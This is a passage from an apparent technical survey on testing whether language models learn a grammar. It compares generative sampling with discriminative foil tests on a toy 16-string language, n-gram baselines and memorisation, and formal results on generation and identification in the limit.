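Results for the whole language are similar. A string of n digits has 17n + 7 one-edit foils, so there are 2,152 pairs of a string and a foil. The bigram model gives the foil a probability of zero in all but 32 of these pairs, two for each grammatical string. Its AUC is 0.993, whether we use total loss or loss per symbol. That is as high as the scores of the fine-tuned models in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, yet 15 out of 16 of its samples are ungrammatical. A neural network would give the forbidden symbol pairs a small probability instead of zero, but even 1% for each would not change the result for total loss.

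### Why a distant foil can be harder

The string 6 5 needs four insertions to become grammatical, so it is much further from the language than the 109 foils above. The bigram model gives it a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is 32 times the probability of any grammatical string. The string 6 4 5, also four edits away, has the same probability, so these two strings make up a quarter of the model's samples. Using loss per symbol does not correct this ranking, because 6 4 5 averages 0.75 bits and the lowest average of any grammatical string is 0.8.

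This is consistent with the finding that AUC usually rises with the number of edits. Four random edits nearly always put two incompatible digits next to each other, and a bigram model can reject a string on the basis of one such pair. The string 6 5 is hard because 6 can start a string, 5 can follow 6, and 5 can end a string. Difficulty depends on how much of the string a model has to take into account to detect the error, whereas edit distance measures only how much of the string would have to change.

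Real language models go through a stage like this. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 snapshots of models taken during training with n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. In transformers and two other designs, the networks' probabilities first correlated most strongly with word frequency, then with bigram probabilities, then with longer n-grams. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, help explain why a model can get stuck at such a stage. They trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous three. The loss levelled off for long periods at the values that shorter n-grams would achieve. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the gradient, which determines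 how training changes the weights, almost vanishes at these solutions. A model whose training stopped on one of these plateaus could resemble the bigram model above.

### A model that has memorised four strings

The second model divides 99% of its probability evenly among these four strings:

- 6 5 8 7 3 1
- 6 4 5 9 8 7 1 2 3
- 8 7 1 2 3 6 4 5
- 9 8 7 3 1 6 5

It spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all 435,781,620 strings of six to nine digits. At least 99% of its samples are valid, so a test that counted only valid samples would rank it far above the bigram model.

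But the memorising model has learned nothing about the other twelve grammatical strings. It gives each of them a probability of 0.01/435,781,620, the same as every ungrammatical string of six to nine digits. Their total losses are therefore identical, and the AUC for separating unseen grammatical strings from foils of these lengths is 0.5. If loss is measured per symbol, the longer string gets the lower loss, whether or not it is grammatical. The test must use unseen strings because the four memorised ones would give an AUC of 1.

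The problem shows up in the model's loss on unseen strings, which is 35.3 bits against a floor of 4. The loss on the memorised strings is 2.0 bits, below the floor because the model gives each of them about a quarter of its probability instead of a sixteenth. Random sampling would hardly ever show that the model can produce any other grammatical string, since one of the other twelve turns up about once in 3.6 billion samples.

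A model that has learned a language can still do better on its training strings than on unseen ones. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* counts a training string as memorised once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the model would reach without training on it. By this measure, models memorised some strings before they reached their best loss on the test set. The loss on unseen strings shows whether the model has also learned the language. Here it is 35.3 bits, which is worse than the 29 bits that a uniform guess among all strings of six to nine digits would give.

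These two models are extreme cases of what *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes as a trade-off between validity and breadth. The bigram model can produce the whole language, but also a great deal outside it. Almost all of the memorising model's output is valid, but it covers only a quarter of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) notes that even the most advanced language models both produce invalid output and repeat a narrow range of valid output.

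### Running an n-gram baseline

The simplest way to find out whether a set of foils is too easy is to run n-gram models on it. If a bigram model scores 0.993, then a neural network's 0.993 is no evidence that it has learned more than pairs. Longer n-grams give a stricter check. Fitting them exactly to the 16-string language gives:

| Model | Symbols it looks back | Average loss (bits) | Valid samples | AUC, one-edit foils |
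|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 1 | 8 | 6.25% | 0.993 |
| Trigram | 2 | 6 | 25% | 1 |
| 4-gram | 3 | 5.5 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 5-gram | 4 | 5 | 50% | 1 |
| 6-gram | 5 | 4.75 | 62.5% | 1 |
| 7-gram | 6 | 4.25 | 87.5% | 1 |
| 8-gram | 7 | 4 | 100% | 1 |

Every model from the trigram upwards gets a perfect score on one-edit foils. A trigram model detects when an A is finished, so it rejects both 6 5 8 7 1 and 6 5 8 7 3, but it cannot determine whether the string still needs a B. A quarter of its samples are a B alone, and another quarter are a C and an A with no B. Leaving out a B takes at least two edits, so no one-edit foil tests for this mistake. On this language, the supposedly strictest discriminative test cannot distinguish a model with 25% valid samples from a perfect one.

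Researchers use the same check in English. *BLiMP* (2019), a large set of minimal pairs, included a 5-gram model among its baselines. The 5-gram model had the lowest overall accuracy and did poorly in every category, which suggested that local word patterns alone would not solve the benchmark. But a 5-gram model can still do well on many individual constructions. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues trained two 5-gram models, one on words and one on only parts of speech, from the same transcripts of speech to children that had been used to train a small transformer. At least one of the 5-gram models beat the transformer on about a third of *BLiMP*'s 67 constructions, and on 11 of the 23 in Zorro, a simpler benchmark.

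The baseline therefore needs a separate score for each kind of foil. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer trained on 10 million words with a 5-gram model trained on the same text. On when English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna", the transformer scored 77.7% and the 5-gram model 77.4%, so the transformer's score alone doesn't show that it learned the rule. On pronouns such as "herself", the transformer scored 52.8% and the 5-gram model 45.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

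The type of n-gram baseline matters too, because a weak one would make the test look harder than it is. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set of minimal pairs, uses a word 5-gram model and adds a character n-gram model, because character n-grams had worked better than word n-grams on an earlier set of minimal pairs.

### Foils with only legal fragments

If the baseline does too well, the experimenter can build foils that the baseline cannot reject. Every fragment of n symbols in such a foil must occur somewhere in the language, counting the start and end of the string as symbols. The experimenter can sample strings from an n-gram model fitted to the language and keep only those that fail the membership check. For a regular language, the experimenter can instead intersect an automaton that accepts strings made only of legal fragments with one that accepts ungrammatical strings, then sample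 from the result.

With fragments of two symbols, the 16-string language has 32 such foils at a distance of one edit. All have a faulty A, which is a lone 1 or a lone 3 in half of them and 3 1 2 3 or 1 2 3 1 in the other half. With fragments of five symbols, only 20 foils exist at any distance. Four consist of a C and an A without a B, such as 8 7 3 1, and 16 have a B at both ends, such as 6 5 8 7 3 1 6 5. These 20 foils test whether the model keeps track of which blocks the string has already used. A 5-gram model gives 8 7 3 1 twice the probability of any grammatical string.

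Psychologists who teach artificial grammars to people have long faced the same problem. *Implicit structured sequence learning* describes associative chunk strength, a measure of how often the two- and three-letter pieces of a test string occurred in training. If grammatical strings have higher chunk strength than ungrammatical ones, people can do well on the test by recognising familiar pieces. *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia* therefore includes 30 new ungrammatical strings made up of common pairs, which anyone relying on pairs will tend to accept. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* instead corrects for familiar pieces statistically. When counting pieces, it marks the start and end of each string with special symbols, because people notice the edges. In the example above, seven of the 107 foils that the bigram model rejects are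 wrong only at an edge.

### Foils from a model's own samples

Another kind of foil comes from sampling the model under test. The experimenter runs the membership check on the samples and keeps the ungrammatical ones, which are mistakes the model makes. With these foils, the bigram model's AUC by total loss falls from 0.993 to 0.36, and the 5-gram model's falls from 1 to 0.5. Nearly two thirds of the bigram model's foils have a higher probability than any grammatical string.

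Okanohara and Tsujii (2007), in *A Discriminative Language Model with Pseudo-Negative Samples*, used a similar idea to train classifiers for English. They fitted a trigram model to a large corpus, sampled sentences from it, and labelled them all as incorrect. A linear classifier that used three-word sequences could barely separate the samples from real sentences, with 51.3% accuracy. A classifier that could combine several such sequences reached 73.7%. To check the labels, they asked a native speaker to judge a selection of the sentences. The speaker accepted all the real ones and only one of the samples, but took an average of 25 seconds per sentence. Two automatic parsers could not replace the speaker, because they found a structure for every sampled sentence.

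A model by definition gives its own samples a reasonable probability, so even a good model will score badly on its own mistakes. The 7-gram model has an AUC of only 0.69 on its own ungrammatical samples, although it rarely produces any. Each model is also tested on different foils, so the scores are not comparable. A fairer comparison pools the ungrammatical samples from several models and tests every model on all of them. The pool should include samples from n-gram models, because an accurate neural network produces few foils. If 99% of its samples are valid, a thousand samples yield only about ten. The memorising model's mistakes would add little, since they are random digits.

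### Reporting coverage

Better foils do not expose every kind of memorisation. Suppose we change the memorising model so that the remaining 1% of its probability follows the grammar exactly instead of covering random strings. All its samples are now valid, but 99% of them are still the same four strings. Every foil has probability zero, so the AUC is 1 for any choice of foils.

Loss only partly reveals this. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes this kind of mixture for images. A model that uses a good component only 1% of the time has a loss at most log 100, or 6.6 bits, higher per string than a model that always uses it. On the 16-string language, this raises the loss on unseen strings from 4 bits to 10.6, which is easy to notice. On strings of 250 symbols, it adds less than 0.03 bits per symbol, which an experimenter could easily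 mistake for ordinary imperfection.

Asking the model to complete the beginning of a string can also miss the problem. Once the beginning no longer matches any memorised string, only the good component could have produced it, so the model completes it perfectly. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing parts of an image.

Counting new strings reveals the memorisation. A perfect model would produce strings other than the four memorised ones in 75% of its samples, but this model does so in only 0.75%. Its recall at λ = 1 is 0.26, meaning that it covers about a quarter of the language in the right proportions.

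Chemists face the same problem when they use models to propose new molecules, which they often write as strings. *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for such models, includes a baseline that copies molecules at random from the training data. This baseline scores 1.000 on validity and 0.000 on novelty. A recurrent network scores 0.959 on validity and 0.912 on novelty, so ranking by validity alone would put the copier above the network. High novelty is not enough either, because another method scored 1.000 on validity and 0.994 on novelty but matched the properties of the training molecules less closely than the recurrent network did.

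When a language is too large to list, experimenters often compare how frequently different parts of the grammar appear. Allen-Zhu and Li checked how often each placeholder occurred at each position in their models' samples. Such checks can miss memorisation if they look at one choice at a time. The four memorised strings above use every rule exactly as often as the grammar does. Two start with a B, two contain 6 5, two contain 9 8 7 and two contain 3 1. Counting pairs of choices reveals the memorisation, because 6 5 always appears with 3 1, and 6 4 5 always appears with 1 2 3. In the full language, each of these combinations occurs only a quarter of the time.

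## Whether success at one task implies success at the other

The bigram and memorising models of the 16-string language show that a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Both models are crude, but several theorems address whether a better learner with enough examples would succeed at both tasks. Most of these theorems allow the learner unlimited examples and computing power, so their negative results apply to any kind of model.

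### Gold's theorem: naming the language

E. Mark Gold's "Language identification in the limit" (1967) analyses learning as a game. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An opponent secretly picks one of them, the target, and shows the learner only strings from it, one at a time. The opponent chooses the order and may repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in the target. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target, and the opponent never says whether the guess is right. If all the learner's guesses are right from some step onwards, it has identified the target in the limit.

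A simple family of languages shows why this is often impossible. The strings are the integers, written in digits. One candidate language contains all the integers, and for every integer n, another candidate contains n and every integer above it.

Suppose a learner could identify every language in this family. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this continued forever, the target would be "0 and up", so the learner must guess "0 and up" at some point. When it does, the opponent shows −1, then resumes counting up until the learner guesses "−1 and up". Then the opponent shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is "all integers". But the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses, so it has not identified the target.

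This is a simplified version of the proof that *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives for arithmetic progressions. The difficulty is that some candidates contain others. A new example will eventually contradict a guess that is too small, but no example can contradict one that is too large.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which families avoid the problem. Each language L in the family needs a finite set of its own strings such that no candidate containing that set is a proper subset of L, and a program must be able to list these sets. For "5 and up", the set containing only 5 works. For "all integers", no finite set works, because any finite set with smallest member m is also contained in "m and up", which is a proper subset of "all integers". Every finite family meets the condition, but the family of all regular languages does not.

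Gold's negative result applies to learners that see only grammatical strings, as language models usually do, and not to recognisers trained on labelled strings. If a learner eventually sees every possible string, labelled as inside or outside the target language, it can always guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target eventually disagrees with a label, so the learner settles on the target.

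### Generating valid strings without naming the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. At each step, the learner must produce a string that the opponent has not shown yet. It generates in the limit if, from some step on, every string it produces belongs to the target language.

Generation is easy in the family of integers, because the learner can produce a number larger than any it has seen, and that number belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. The learner is right from the first step without ever having to identify the target.

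Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can generate in the limit from every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its members can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, as the regular languages and the context-free languages can. The languages must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new strings.

An obvious strategy is to generate from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples. This fails when an earlier candidate contains the target, since no example will ever rule that candidate out. The proof instead uses what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also fits them. The argument has three steps:

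1. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so. Only finitely many candidates come before it, and each one that does not contain the target lacks some string of it. Once the opponent has shown all these missing strings, the only earlier candidates that still fit are those that contain the target.
2. The critical languages are nested, each a subset of the one before, because a critical language is by definition a subset of every earlier candidate that fits.
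3. At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates, finds the last critical one and produces a new string from it. Once the target is critical and among the first t candidates, the last critical one is either the target or a subset of it, so the string is valid.

The learner cannot detect when it has reached this stage. The theorem also requires the collection to be countable. When uncountable collections are allowed, *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives two collections that each allow generation in the limit, although their union does not.

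### Detecting invalid output

A learner that produces only valid strings may be unable to recognise invalid ones. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that receives examples from the target language and can check whether any given string is among a generator's possible outputs. The detector must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether all those outputs are valid. They proved that such a detector exists for a countable collection of languages exactly when the collection is identifiable in Gold's sense.

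A learner that can identify the target can serve as a detector by comparing the generator's outputs with its current guess, checking more strings at each step. A detector can also be used to identify the target, by running a copy of it on each candidate as if the candidate were a generator's set of outputs. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains strings from outside the target, and the examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of it. The first candidate to survive both checks is the target, so this procedure solves Gold's problem.

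For example, a generator that can produce any integer always gives valid output if the target is "all integers", but not if the target is "−50 and up". The opponent can keep showing numbers from −50 up until the detector calls the generator invalid, then show a smaller number and start again, as in Gold's game. Karbasi and colleagues found that labelled examples make detection possible for every countable collection, because the detector only has to wait for a string that is marked invalid and that the generator can produce.

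When a learner sees only grammatical strings, success at generating grammatical strings does not imply success at detecting ungrammatical ones. In the family of integers, for example, the same examples are enough for generation but not for detection.

### The price is breadth

A learner that always produces a number larger than any it has seen will never produce a negative one once it has seen 0, even if the target is "all integers". Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has a similar weakness, since it may keep moving to smaller subsets of the target. They left open whether every valid generator must give up breadth in this way.

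Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, answered this for a demanding definition of breadth. A learner generates exhaustively if, when the examples stop at any sufficiently late step and it keeps generating forever, it makes only finitely many mistakes, and the strings it has seen and those it ever produces together cover the whole target. They proved that this is impossible for the same family of integers. While the opponent shows "0 and up", the learner must reach a point where it would produce only finitely many numbers below 0 if the examples stopped. The opponent then shows −1 and continues with examples from "−1 and up" until the learner would produce only finitely many numbers below −1. Repeating this forever shows every integer, so the target is "all integers", but at infinitely many steps the learner would miss infinitely many negative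 numbers if the examples stopped there.

Random examples do not help in general. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replaced the opponent with random draws from an unknown distribution that covers the whole target. They considered generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including all generators that build strings one symbol at a time. If such a generator eventually produced exactly the unseen strings of the target, a learner could identify the target by comparing each candidate with the generator's possible outputs and the examples combined. So no such generator can achieve both validity and breadth on a family that is not identifiable.

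The same three researchers removed the restriction on generators in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), at least for Gold's original game. They proved that a generator can produce every unseen string of the target, and nothing invalid, exactly when the family is identifiable. Allowing the generator to miss finitely many strings makes the task easier, but it remains impossible for the regular languages as a whole. If the generator must also eventually stop changing, the easier task again requires an identifiable family.

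Charikar and Pabbaraju give a family of languages that shows how tolerating a few mistakes can help. The candidates are "all integers" and, for every n, "all integers except n". No learner can identify the target, because the opponent can always hold back one more number. But a learner that ignores the examples and produces 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on makes at most one mistake and eventually produces every integer in the target.

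These definitions do not fit neural models directly. A softmax model can produce any string, so it has complete breadth and is never fully valid. The theorems apply once the experimenter adds a probability cut-off, such as Hewitt and colleagues' ε.

### How much of a language a valid generator can cover

In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei asked how much of the target a valid generator can cover without having to cover all of it. They put the target's strings in a fixed order and computed the share of the first N that the learner ever produces. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning as N grows. The original algorithm has density zero on some targets. Kleinberg and Wei found another whose density always stays above a fixed positive constant, which *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026)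 gives as 1/8.

*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) asked for the best possible constant, and *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that it is 1/2 for every countable collection. No learner can guarantee more, because the opponent can usually show the earliest string that neither side has named and only rarely go back to show strings the learner named first. Each side names one string per step, so the learner is first to name at most about half of them.

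A generator can average 1/2 and still leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* also proves that, for some countable collections, every eventually valid generator leaves arbitrarily long stretches of the target nearly empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) quantifies a related trade-off between local coverage of one language and the guarantee for the rest. In one of its constructions, a generator that guarantees density x on one particular language and density y on every other language must have x + y ≤ 1/2.

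Density also depends on the order in which the strings are listed. With an infinite language, listing the learner's strings earlier raises the density, even though the learner produces the same set.

### What the limits leave open about finite training

A learner can generate in the limit and still be wrong for the first billion steps. In the original theorem, the number of steps before the learner is always right depends on the target and the order of the examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju removed the dependence on order. If the target is in place i on the list, their algorithm is right after at most max(i, m + 1) different examples. Here m is the size of the largest finite overlap between the target and any group of candidates before it, or zero if there is no finite overlap. In the family of integers, all such overlaps are infinite, so a target in place 1,000 needs at most 1,000 examples.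 The learner still cannot tell when it has seen enough, because it does not know the target's place. The bound can also be very loose. In this family, a learner that always produces a larger number is right after one example.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, when examples are drawn at random, the chance of failing to generate validly can fall exponentially with the number of examples. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so the result does not give the number of examples a particular experiment needs.

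Density over an entire run is also a poor measure of a model whose training has stopped, because it counts every string the learner has ever produced, including any it can no longer produce. Kleinberg and Wei studied learners that choose a candidate language at each step and eventually choose only subsets of the target. For some targets, any such learner must keep returning to candidates whose density in the target is close to zero, even if it also reaches dense ones infinitely often. Stopping such a learner at an arbitrary step could leave it with a sparse candidate or a dense one.

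The negative results also concern families of languages, while an experiment usually tests one language. Gold's theorem rules out a learner that identifies every regular language from positive examples alone, but it allows success on any particular one. For example, a learner that always names the same language identifies that language perfectly. A neural network's design and training make some languages easier for it to learn than others, and the language under test may be among the easier ones.

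### A bound for any trained model

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a result that applies to a single model after any amount of training. They divide a finite set of strings into valid strings V and errors E. As before, p is the distribution of the language, which gives errors no probability, and q is the model's distribution, so the model's rate of invalid output is q(E).

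To turn the model into a classifier, accept a string if q(s) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of the test strings come from p and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. In the terms used so far, this is a discriminative test with random foils and a fixed threshold on total loss. If c is the share of test strings that the classifier gets wrong, then

q(E) ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

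and A is the set of accepted strings. The term δ measures calibration at this one threshold. It is zero if the model produces accepted strings as often as the language does.

The proof takes a few lines. Let B be the set of rejected strings. Each half of the test contributes half of its error rate to c, so

2c = |A ∩ E|/|E| + p(B)

Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so q(A ∩ E) is at least |A ∩ E|/|E|. That covers the first term. For the second, p(B) is at most q(B) + δ, because δ is also the difference between q(B) and p(B). The probability q(B) consists of rejected errors and rejected valid strings. There are at most |V| rejected valid strings, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. Therefore

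2c ≤ q(A ∩ E) + q(B ∩ E) + |V|/|E| + δ = q(E) + |V|/|E| + δ

and rearranging gives the bound.

Three simple models show when success at one task is informative about success at the other. The first is the bigram model of the 16-string language, with strings of up to 100 digits, which include nearly everything the model produces. The second is the memorising model, with strings of six to nine digits. The third is the model of Parity that treats each of 20 symbols as a coin flip.

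| Model | Classification error c | \|V\|/\|E\| | δ | Lower bound | Actual invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.94 |
| Memorising | 0.375 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Good classification does not imply good generation, even with δ close to zero. The bigram model accepts all 16 grammatical strings, rejects nearly every random error, and is well calibrated at the threshold, but 15 out of 16 of its samples are invalid. The invalid strings it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible errors, so a uniform sample of errors almost never includes them.

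The memorising model rejects 12 of the 16 grammatical strings, so it gets 75% of the grammatical half of the test wrong and c is 0.375. Its rate of invalid output is still low because it is badly calibrated, with 99% of its output above the threshold compared with 25% of the language. The bound is almost exact here. For Parity the bound is useless, because there are as many valid strings as errors, so the term |V|/|E| is 1 and cancels everything else.

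The inequality also limits classification error. A perfectly calibrated model with 1% invalid output has a classification error of at most 0.5% plus half of |V|/|E|. Good generation implies good discrimination in this sense, but only when the test's invalid strings are drawn at random. In a language of a million equally likely strings, a model could spread its 1% of invalid output evenly over a thousand near misses. Each would have a probability of 1/100,000, ten times that of a typical grammatical string. A test that used only those near misses as its invalid strings would give an AUC near zero.

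### When to expect calibration

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small. They consider multiplying the probability of every accepted string by a factor s, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the derivative with respect to s of the average loss on strings from the language, measured in natural logarithms, is q(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the loss. A model that can make such adjustments and has reached a minimum of this loss therefore has δ equal to zero.

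The argument concerns loss on the language, whereas training minimises loss on the training strings. The memorising model has a very low training loss but a δ of 0.74. Kalai and colleagues suggest estimating δ by comparing the share of training strings above the threshold with the share of the model's own samples above it. For the memorising model these shares would be 100% and 99%, so the comparison would not reveal the large δ. An experimenter should therefore use strings that were not in the training data. Further training can also change calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

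They also prove a version that does not require calibration, for prompts with exactly one valid answer. One of their examples concerns grammar. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same prompt starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the pronoun from only the previous two words, "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. If these two answers are the only options and both prompts are equally common, the model is wrong exactly half the time.

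Kalai and colleagues describe valid generation as harder than classification, while in the game in the limit, generation looks easier than detection. The results differ mostly because they define generation differently. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may restrict itself to a narrow part of the language, which usually makes it badly calibrated, and the 2025 bound accounts for that miscalibration through δ. Kalai and colleagues' classification test also gives the experimenter labelled errors, which the learner in the game never sees.

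Errors are hardest to avoid where there is no pattern to learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, which Kalai and colleagues later extended. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Most grammar is more regular than birthdays, but it also has arbitrary exceptions.

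### What people conclude from missing forms

English speakers say both "I opened the door" and "The door opened". They say "The rabbit disappeared" but not "I disappeared the rabbit". Children are rarely told that such a sentence is wrong, so they have to learn the exception some other way. Johnson (2004) describes how researchers use Gold's theorem to argue that this takes innate knowledge of language. But the theorem allows an opponent to choose the learner's sentences and withhold a grammatical one for any length of time, so the learner can conclude nothing from its absence. A learner who assumes that the sentences are a fair sample of what people say can treat a long absence as evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical.

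Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, tested whether people use such evidence. They taught 22 people an artificial language with four verbs and three possible word orders. Everyone saw 96 sentences, 72 grammatical and 24 ungrammatical, each describing an animated scene:

| Verb | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
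|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 9 grammatical | 9 grammatical | 6 ungrammatical |
| V2 | 3 ungrammatical | 18 grammatical | 3 ungrammatical |
| V3 | 18 grammatical | 3 ungrammatical | 3 ungrammatical |
| V4 | 18 grammatical | never shown | 6 ungrammatical |

The experiment tested whether people would accept V4 in order 2. In the generative condition, they heard an adult who always spoke grammatically and a child who never did. In the discriminative condition, they judged whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned whether they were right. Both conditions used the same sentences and gave the same information about which were grammatical.

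Hsu and Griffiths first ran two statistical models on the language. The generative model used only the grammatical sentences to estimate how often each verb appears in each order. It estimated that V4 never appears in order 2, so it classified the combination as ungrammatical. The discriminative model was a logistic regression, which adds up weights for the verb, the order and their combination. Order 2 appeared in 27 grammatical sentences and 3 ungrammatical ones, and V4 appeared in 18 grammatical sentences and 6 ungrammatical ones, so the model gave both positive weights. Because the data had no examples of V4 in order 2, nothing offset those weights, and the model classified the combination as grammatical.

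People behaved much like the corresponding models. Those in the generative condition, who were learning how a speaker talks, overwhelmingly rejected V4 in order 2, while most of those in the discriminative condition accepted it (χ²(1) = 7.28, p = 0.007). Only the generative group treated the absence of a form as evidence against it.

The experiment was small, and another difference between the groups complicates the result. V1 is grammatical in orders 1 and 2, but people in the generative condition accepted it in those orders only 68% and 72% of the time, compared with 100% in the discriminative condition. Many people in the generative condition thought a verb could have only one order. They may have rejected V4 in order 2 partly for that reason, rather than because they noticed that this combination was missing.

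Participants also described new scenes in the language. Most people in the discriminative condition judged V4 acceptable in order 2, but the group used that order in only 20% of its sentences with V4. Because their sentences mostly followed what they had seen, a generative test alone would have given little evidence that they considered the missing form grammatical.

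## Tests of whether the model tracks the grammar's states

Loss and AUC each reduce a model's behaviour on whole strings to a single number, and very different models can get the same number. On the example language, a lookup table could have the same loss as a network that tracked which blocks it had already written. Even a model with a systematic fault can score perfectly, as the trigram model did on one-edit foils. An experimenter can learn more by stopping partway through a string and examining what the model allows next.

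### Legal next symbols

A prefix is the beginning of a string, and it can be empty or the whole string. A symbol is legal after a prefix if some grammatical string starts with the prefix followed by that symbol. The end symbol is legal if the prefix is itself a grammatical string. In the example language, the legal set is {8, 9} after 6 5, {6} after 8 7 3 1, and {end} after 6 5 8 7 3 1.

A model can be scored by listing the symbols that reach a chosen probability threshold after each prefix and comparing the list with the legal set. A more lenient test is whether the model's most likely symbol is legal. The 16 strings have 66 different prefixes, counting the empty one and the complete strings. The bigram model's most likely symbol is legal after 52 of them, but its list matches the legal set after only 32. After a 3, for example, its list always contains 1, 6 and the end symbol, though only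 one of these is ever legal at a time.

The 5-gram model correctly identifies the full set of allowed next symbols after 54 prefixes. The other 12 all end in a finished A, such as 8 7 3 1. After these, the model allows both 6 and the end symbol because it can no longer detect whether the string began with a B.

### When two prefixes are equivalent

Two prefixes can have the same legal next symbols and still need different treatment later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, rests on a stricter comparison. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations complete them:

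| Prefix | Continuations that complete it |
|---|---|
| 6 5 9 8 7 | 3 1, 1 2 3 |
| 6 4 5 8 7 | 3 1, 1 2 3 |
| 8 7 | 3 1 6 5, 3 1 6 4 5, 1 2 3 6 5, 1 2 3 6 4 5 |

The prefixes 6 5 9 8 7 and 6 4 5 8 7 are equivalent, so a model doesn't need to retain which of them was in its input. The prefix 8 7 is not equivalent to either, although a 1 or a 3 must come next in all three cases. Adding 3 1 completes 6 5 9 8 7, but 8 7 3 1 still needs a B.

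By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and its smallest automaton has one state for each class. The 66 prefixes of the example language fall into 20 classes. One more state, the dead state, covers every string that no continuation can complete. The 20 classes have only 12 different sets of legal next symbols, so a model could confuse eight pairs of states without making an immediate mistake.

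### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this theorem to design two measures for language models. They proved that a model allows exactly the right strings if and only if its set of next symbols is correct after every legal prefix. But a model can predict next symbols almost perfectly without tracking the state at all. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board. With 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because few positions have a full column. In a smaller example, two boards have the same legal next moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

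Vafa and colleagues therefore look for the point where two states start to differ. The boundary between two states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second. Between 6 5 8 7 and 8 7, it consists of "3 1 end" and "1 2 3 end". The model also has a boundary between any two prefixes, made up of the shortest continuations that it allows after one but not the other. It allows a continuation if every symbol in it reaches a probability of at least ε. Comparing the boundaries gives three scores:

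- **Compression precision** uses two prefixes that lead to the same state. The model scores 1 if it allows the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.
- **Distinction recall** uses two prefixes that lead to different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first prefix but not after the second.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the model's own boundary that is legal after the first prefix but not after the second.

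The 5-gram model passes the compression test on 6 5 9 8 7 and 6 4 5 8 7, but it has zero distinction recall on 6 5 8 7 and 8 7 because it allows "3 1 end" after both. The Connect-4 guesser treats all prefixes alike, so it would get perfect compression and zero distinction recall on every pair, which is why a compression score means little without a distinction score.

Vafa and colleagues could not check every continuation, so they sampled 30 for each compression test, with ε at 0.01. They scored a test 0 if the model allowed even one of these continuations after one prefix but not the other. The true compression score may be lower than the measured one, because more samples could reveal more failures.

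### Taxi routes through Manhattan

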